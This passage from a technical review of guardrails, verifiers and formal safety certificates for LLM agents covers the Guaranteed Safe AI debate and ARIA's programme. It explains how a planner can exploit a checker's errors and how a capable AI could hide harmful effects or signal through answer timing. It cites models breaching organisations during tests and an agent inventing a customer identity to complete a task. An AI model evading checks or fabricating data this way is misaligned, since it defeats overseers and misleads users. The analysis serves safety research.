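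The interval models discussed earlier treat the agent's actions as given and bound their effects. ProbGuard's chain also includes the agent's habits, so it may become wrong when a company replaces the language model behind the agent. ProbGuard can use the chain to warn that the agent tends to skip a comparison, but the chain contains no information about B if none of the 200 runs involved a locked record.

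### Language models as simulators

Several recent guardrails ask a language model to predict what an action will lead to. This approach needs no contracts and no records from the particular platform, and it can predict effects that nobody has written down. But a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look harmless. Yu adds that an agent choosing among many actions will tend to favour those whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

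Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had seven language models predict the consequences of steps in recorded runs. A model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss a substantial share of the risky steps, and predictions further ahead were markedly worse. If only 5 steps in 100 are risky, a predictor that calls every step safe is 95 per cent accurate but misses every risky step. Anyone using a predictor to check plans therefore needs to know its *recall*, the proportion of risky steps that it detects.

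They also tested whether predictions made agents safer. In one condition the agent worked without predictions, in another it could use them as advice, and in a third a predicted violation blocked the action until the agent revised it. In digital workflows, the scores for following safety rules, out of 100, were:

| Agent | No predictions | Advice | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
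| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Blocking improved the score of every agent here, although GLM-5.3-Flash's task-completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. In household tasks, blocking raised the rate of confirmed safe success for Gemini-3.7-Flash from 20 to 33 per cent but lowered it for the other three. Small differences in these results should be read cautiously, because GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success in the household tasks was 5.5 points lower when predictions were available as advice than without them, even though it never asked for one. That difference must be due to chance or the changed instructions.

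Blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in the digital workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the prediction. Correct predictions also weren't enough to prevent all violations, since agents still broke rules later in runs where the researchers had verified the predictions for individual actions in a sandbox.

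*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) compares simulated and actual results in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. An agent played games simulated by a language model, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine. Plans made in a simulator that didn't know the other players' moves succeeded far less often in the engine than plans the agent had made using the engine itself. The language models also mispredicted the effects of actions that nobody had taken in the recorded games. Safety checks often involve such actions. For example, a company that has never deleted a volume with a snapshot has no record of what happens to the snapshot.

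### The verifier tax

An agent can still fail at its task when a verifier blocks its unsafe calls. In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues emphasize an experiment in which a verifier stopped 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this gap the *verifier tax*.

The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term for the extra conversation and computing that verification requires. The paper tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, and the third added the company's policy to what the verifier was given. Each model ran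 each task three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

The verifier was a language model reading text, and it could reject a proposal up to three times in a row. After the third rejection, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, which happened in only 28 episodes. The table compares direct tool calls with the third design.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
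|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the table from Dantas and colleagues, safe success was close to zero without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one. This doesn't support their summary that enforcement reduced safe success. The clear drawback was that the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

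Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. An audit program found violations of this kind in 93.7 per cent of the model's retail episodes.

The 94 per cent figure is for the same model and domain, but it probably doesn't count the same violations. If the verifier had stopped 94 per cent of them, it would have blocked about 16 proposals for every one that got through. Nearly every retail episode contained a violation, yet the verifier issued only about 2,400 series of rejections across all 1,980 episodes that had a verifier, and over 95 per cent of these series consisted of a single rejection. The most likely explanation is that the verifier rarely recognised invented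 identifiers. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier which only reads text has trouble telling where an identifier came from. They propose a program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained from an earlier tool call.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low" on GRADE, a scale that medical researchers developed to judge how far to trust a finding. This means the true figures are likely to be substantially different from those reported. They started from "High" and took off one level each for limits in the study's design and reporting, its single narrow domain, and the lack of a second study. Seven of the nine main claims in their review have the same rating, including the claim that monitors with formal rules can achieve 100 per cent conformance.

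### Why SOTERIA's results look so different

SOTERIA's agents completed 35 to 90 per cent of retail tasks without a violation, while the agents in the verifier-tax study completed at most 4.4 per cent. Much of this gap comes from differences in the models and in how the studies defined violations. The four models tested in SOTERIA were more capable, and completed 20 to 47 per cent of retail tasks without a violation even when they had no guardrail.

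Whether the "John Doe" case counts as unsafe depends on the definition used. SOTERIA's retail rules require the agent to look up the customer successfully before it changes anything, and the order must belong to a customer whose profile the agent has retrieved. No rule requires the name in the lookup to come from the customer. If the tool accepted an invented name and returned the right account, the run could conform to SOTERIA's rules, but Sah and colleagues would count it as unsafe.

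The systems also respond differently to an unsafe proposal. SOTERIA's monitor is a program that applies formulas to the log, and it never lets a call through just because the agent has proposed it three times. After a block, SOTERIA's agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan, whereas the agents in the verifier-tax study received only a criticism and had to find an alternative themselves. Results from Agent-C, another system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, support the idea that providing an alternative helps. Agent-C steers the language model towards a permitted call while the model is still writing. With GPT-5, this raised conformance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

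Running SOTERIA with the two smaller models, or the text-based verifier with Claude Opus 4.6, under the same definition of a violation could separate these explanations, but no experiment has done this yet. Better recovery would still not help with Unknown A, because the monitor does not block a plan that obeys every rule in the log.

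## Judging what a passed check is worth

When a plan passes, the checker issues a certificate that depends on stated assumptions. For the migration plan that runs a comparison before deleting anything, the certificate might put the risk of losing the records at one in a million. If the assumptions are wrong, the real risk could be thousands of times higher.

### Five questions about a certificate

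Anyone who relies on a certificate can find most of its weak points by asking five questions. The answers below are for the migration with a comparison.

| Question | Possible answer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate models did the check cover? | All four combinations of A and B | The comparison may wrongly report a match |
| What excluded the other models? | The vendor's statement that the comparison reads every record | The statement may describe an older version |
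| Which features does the model lack? | Encryption keys, among others | The only key to the new copy may be on the old volume |
| Will the agent carry out the plan that passed? | A monitor checks every call | The name "old volume" may now point to a different volume |
| When does the certificate expire? | At the platform's next update | An employee may add a record after the comparison |

Separating data from assumptions helps answer the second question. If an engineer deleted a test volume and its snapshot survived, that result is data. To exclude A, the certificate needs both that result and the assumption that the platform treats the company's real volumes the same way.

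An engineer can look for features that nobody thought to model by going through the platform's documentation and marking every term that has no equivalent in the model. This could have revealed the problem in the PocketOS case in advance, since Railway had documented that deleting a volume also removed its backups. Assumptions about the agent's surroundings also need checking. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so an assumption about what the models could reach was false.

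The fourth question is harder when the certificate concerns a physical machine. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof of safety. Buyers can't easily tell whether their machine matches the proof, because it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests combining cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to one system with hardware that resists tampering. For the migration, the checker could store a digital fingerprint of the plan and of each tool's version, and the agent's software could block anything with a different fingerprint. This would catch an altered plan, but not a change the provider made on its own servers without changing the version number.

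A certificate can expire after a particular event as well as on a set date. Dalrymple and colleagues propose running an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. For the migration, even a period of a few minutes may be too long if employees can still write to the old volume.

The reader also needs to know what kind of result the certificate contains. It may be a proof that an event never happens, or a proven upper limit on the event's probability. A weaker certificate contains an estimate that would approach a valid limit if the computer ran long enough. Such an estimate can be too low when someone has to act on it, because the calculation may not have reached the harmful case yet.

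### Why no check can settle an untried action

Suppose two models, M₁ and M₂, give the same probability to every possible record of the actions tried so far but differ on the effects of an action that nobody has tried. A plan that includes this action is harmful under M₁ and harmless under M₂. The check receives the record and the plan, may use random numbers, and either passes or refuses the plan. It passes the plan with probability q.

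The records have the same probabilities under both models, so q is the same whichever model is true. This gives two error rates:

- If M₁ is true, the check passes a harmful plan with probability q.
- If M₂ is true, the check refuses a harmless plan with probability 1 − q.

The two rates always add up to 1, so a check that passes the harmful plan at most 1 per cent of the time must refuse the harmless one at least 99 per cent of the time.

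More data of the same kind can't change this. If nobody has ever deleted a volume that had a snapshot, even a million snapshots and copies contain no information about A. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't help either if none of them includes such a deletion. "Untried" also includes familiar actions in new circumstances, such as copying while a record is locked.

Only a further assumption can separate the two models, and every method that draws conclusions about untried actions relies on one. A Lipschitz bound links each untried point to its neighbours, for example, and an action model with parameters applies the evidence from one volume to all the others. Safe learning of action models sets q to zero instead, but still assumes that its vocabulary covers everything that matters. A direct trial reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After an engineer deletes an empty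 test volume, two models may still agree about empty volumes and disagree about full ones.

### Adding up the risk of wrong assumptions

Let r be the highest risk under any model the check covered, and let ω be the probability that the true model is not among them. If the plan might always cause harm when the truth is missing, then

P(harm) ≤ (1 − ω)r + ω ≤ r + ω.

If r is one in a million and ω is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. That is about ten thousand times r, the figure inside the model. Improving the proof until r is one in a billion would leave the limit at about 1 per cent, but halving ω would roughly halve it.

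This is an upper limit. If only one missing model in ten would lead to a loss, the risk is about 0.1 per cent. But the company would need separate evidence for the "one in ten", and evidence about models that nobody has written down is hard to collect.

Other assumptions add to the total in the same way. The following probabilities are invented for illustration.

| What could be wrong | Probability |
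|---|---|
| The true behaviour of the tools is outside the model set | 0.005 |
| The formula doesn't express the prohibition the company meant | 0.002 |
| The agent carries out something other than the checked plan | 0.002 |
| The proof itself contains an error | 0.001 |
| The plan causes the loss although everything above is in order | 0.000001 |
| **Upper limit on the total** | **0.010001** |

By the union bound, the sum is valid even if the errors tend to occur together. An empty row would not mean zero risk. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, a forum post about proposals of this kind, a reader with experience in cryptography warns that designs with security proofs often turn out to be insecure because the proof or the formal definition of "secure" is wrong. The reader says such mistakes still occur after decades of research on how to avoid them.

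A company could estimate some of these rows from its own history by counting how often an assumption behind an earlier certificate turned out to be false. But by the rule of three, 300 certificates with no such failure would support only an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. No realistic track record could justify a figure of one in a million for the whole table.

The chance that a statistical bound is wrong also adds to the risk. If a procedure runs a plan only when a 95 per cent upper bound on the plan's risk is at or below 0.001, the chance that the procedure causes harm, taken over both the data collection and the run, may be as high as 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051.

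*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars, for which engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent. These averages span many decades, so they don't give the odds for a modern mission, but they show why a perfect result in one row of the table may change the total very little.

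### Errors over long plans

Even a rather good model loses much of its value over a long plan. By the earlier formula (1 − ε)^n, an error probability of 0.001 at each step gives these figures:

| Steps | Probability that the model is right throughout |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 |

A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm, so the true chance of a safe run may be higher. The formula can also underestimate that chance when the errors come from ignorance. If the model has a 0.001 probability of being wrong about A and is right about everything else, a plan with a thousand deletions still has a 0.999 chance of going as predicted throughout. The figure of 0.368 applies when each step carries a new risk, such as another person changing the files.

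*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concludes that guarantees about the physical world will at best be approximate and cover short periods. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the feasible length is an open question, but argues that short guarantees can be enough. She describes a system with two controllers, an advanced one and a simple, cautious one. The checker has to prove only that after the next two steps or so the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If that proof fails, the cautious controller takes over.

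This works well when a safe way back exists at every point. During the first two steps of the migration, the agent can safely stop because the old volume is still there. Step 3 removes it. Whether the records survive then still depends on A and B, and looking only two steps ahead doesn't make that easier to determine. The arrangement is therefore better suited to balancing an electricity grid from minute to minute than to a plan with one irreversible step.

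### Plans that exploit the checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker passes 1 per cent of unsafe plans, and its errors on different plans are independent. If an agent submits 1,000 unsafe plans, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996 per cent. After 69 plans, it is about 50 per cent. Keeping that probability to 1 per cent over 1,000 plans would require a checker that passes no more than about one unsafe plan in 100,000.

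Choosing the best-scoring plan that passes a check can favour unsafe plans, even if the agent intends no harm. A planner normally generates many plans, discards those that fail the check and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose it generates 900 safe plans and 100 unsafe ones, and the checker passes every safe plan but has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing each unsafe one. On average, about 901 plans pass, and a plan chosen from them at random is unsafe about once in 900 times. But unsafe plans are often faster because they leave out a safeguard. If every unsafe plan is faster than every safe one, and the planner takes the fastest plan that passes, it chooses an unsafe plan whenever the checker passes at least one. The probability is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

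Testers who measure the checker's error rate on ordinary plans can greatly underestimate the chance that it is wrong about the plan the agent carries out. They would learn more from testing it on plans that a planner has selected for speed or low cost.

Feedback makes this worse. Real checkers' errors are correlated because they come from particular gaps in the model. An agent whose plan fails for lack of a backup may add a snapshot, resubmit the plan and get a pass. If the contract for deletion leaves out A, the agent has found the gap on its second attempt by responding sensibly to the error message. The checker would pass every other plan with the same flaw.

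If all its assumptions are true, a sound check passes none of the 1,000 unsafe plans. Selecting among plans that pass can therefore yield an unsafe one only if an assumption is false. A company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, or by having a second team build another checker from separate sources. Two checkers that share the same description of deletion would give little extra protection.

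*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a very capable AI system that deliberately hides harmful effects in a solution that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If uniqueness is too strict, the specification could allow a few acceptable solutions. With eight, the system's choice would convey about three bits.

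For the migration, the specification would have to fix every file name and the order of all the steps, because the agent could misuse any choice left to it. A critic in the comments asked what share of economically valuable work would allow proofs of this kind. Another reader pointed out that a system could also convey information through how long it takes to answer.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

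Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can build adequate models of biology, people or society. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

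Ammann replies that a guarantee requires much less than a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could test each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane each time. If no viral protein can open a way into the cell, the virus is harmless to humans. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because an over-approximation usually rules out some safe cases along with the harmful ones.

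The reply rebuts the claim that only a full simulation would do, but it is less convincing as a guarantee that a DNA sequence is harmless. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a test of how viruses enter cells wouldn't cover. Testing proteins in pairs would also miss two viral proteins that let a virus into a cell only when they act together. Likewise, a reviewer of the migration who considers A and B separately misses the danger they pose together.

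Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the position paper, defends a more modest proposal in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine keeps to the list, because the proof would be about the machine rather than the human body. The board would still have to judge the biology, and new sequences would have to wait for its approval.

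The two sides disagree less about predicting human behaviour than their titles suggest. Ammann writes that Guaranteed Safe AI suits fields with solid scientific knowledge and no chaotic behaviour, and she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. She also excludes problems that depend on what individuals do, unless a regularity such as the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable. Such predictions can fail when people's actions are not independent. If 1,000 employees each lock a record with probability 0.01, independently of one another, about ten records will be locked. If they all have the same deadline, hundreds may be locked.

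One critic asked how anybody could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A reader suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, and limiting how much the AI system may communicate. The suggestion has the right logical form, but nobody knows the number, and a one-bit answer to "Is it safe to delete the old volume?" could be enough to lose the records.

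The defenders' most general argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and Guaranteed Safe AI at least makes them explicit. Anyone who relies on ordinary testing, for example, assumes that the tests resemble real use. But some approaches may still be more uncertain than others, depending on how likely their assumptions are to fail. Making assumptions explicit lets people question them one by one and put a probability on each, but it can also create false confidence if readers think the list is complete.

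The argument that models can represent their own uncertainty faces the problem raised earlier, that the resulting bounds can be too wide to use. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro illustrates this with x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into ten parts narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. However, splitting the ranges of twenty uncertain quantities this way would produce 10^20 combinations. Better methods track how the quantities are related, but it has to be shown in each case that they keep the bounds narrow enough to use.

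In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even small language models are far too large for formal verification. Ammann answers that the proof would concern the world model and the proposed output, so the objection matters only where a large neural network is part of the world model. Hatfield-Dodds also argues, in the comments on Ammann's post, that monitoring a running system would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on assumptions, monitoring is the natural way to find out whether they still hold.

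His complaint about scope is harder to answer. He writes that advocates cite well-understood, closed fields to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is needed. Ammann answers that narrow applications, such as secure software and power grids, would reduce the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from chatbots and other uses that she herself excludes.

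Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how soon AI could help. Dickson expects it to speed up proofs, but sees little evidence that anything less than a superintelligence, which would arrive too late, will solve the earlier problem of building models. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples while people audit the result. Her evidence is stronger for proofs than for models. The translation errors in the work of Ramani and colleagues suggest that people will still need to do the audit.

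A bet could provide a small test. Hatfield-Dodds offered odds of up to ten to one that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a formal proof that no one can pick it, and a supporter of Guaranteed Safe AI accepted. The terms, set out in the comments on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, require at least three physical copies of the lock, with a first deadline at the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10 per cent, because no suitable project had started in the previous six months. Losing for that reason would be stronger evidence of too little effort than of infeasibility. The participants did find one real difficulty in defining what counts as picking a lock.

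### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest practical test of these ideas has been a programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple (2024) published its original thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks each output before it takes effect.

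In the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof, and aimed to make society more resilient instead of hoping for such an agreement.

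The first part of the change was public by late 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that improving the tools now seemed more useful than investing in special AI systems to use them. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get a similar system without one.

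ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. Existing projects in that area continue to their planned end. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

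Failed modelling is not among these reasons, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But the programme will produce less evidence on the disputed question. Dickson already accepted that formal verification can remove bugs from software. His doubts were about the physical and social world, where some work continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. Ammann also lists energy, transport and medical devices as possible later applications.

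The new thesis acknowledges that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. ARIA is funding tools to help them by pointing out hidden assumptions and generating counterexamples. For the migration, a useful tool would prompt the engineer to check whether a snapshot survives the deletion of its volume before anyone relied on a proof that assumed it did.
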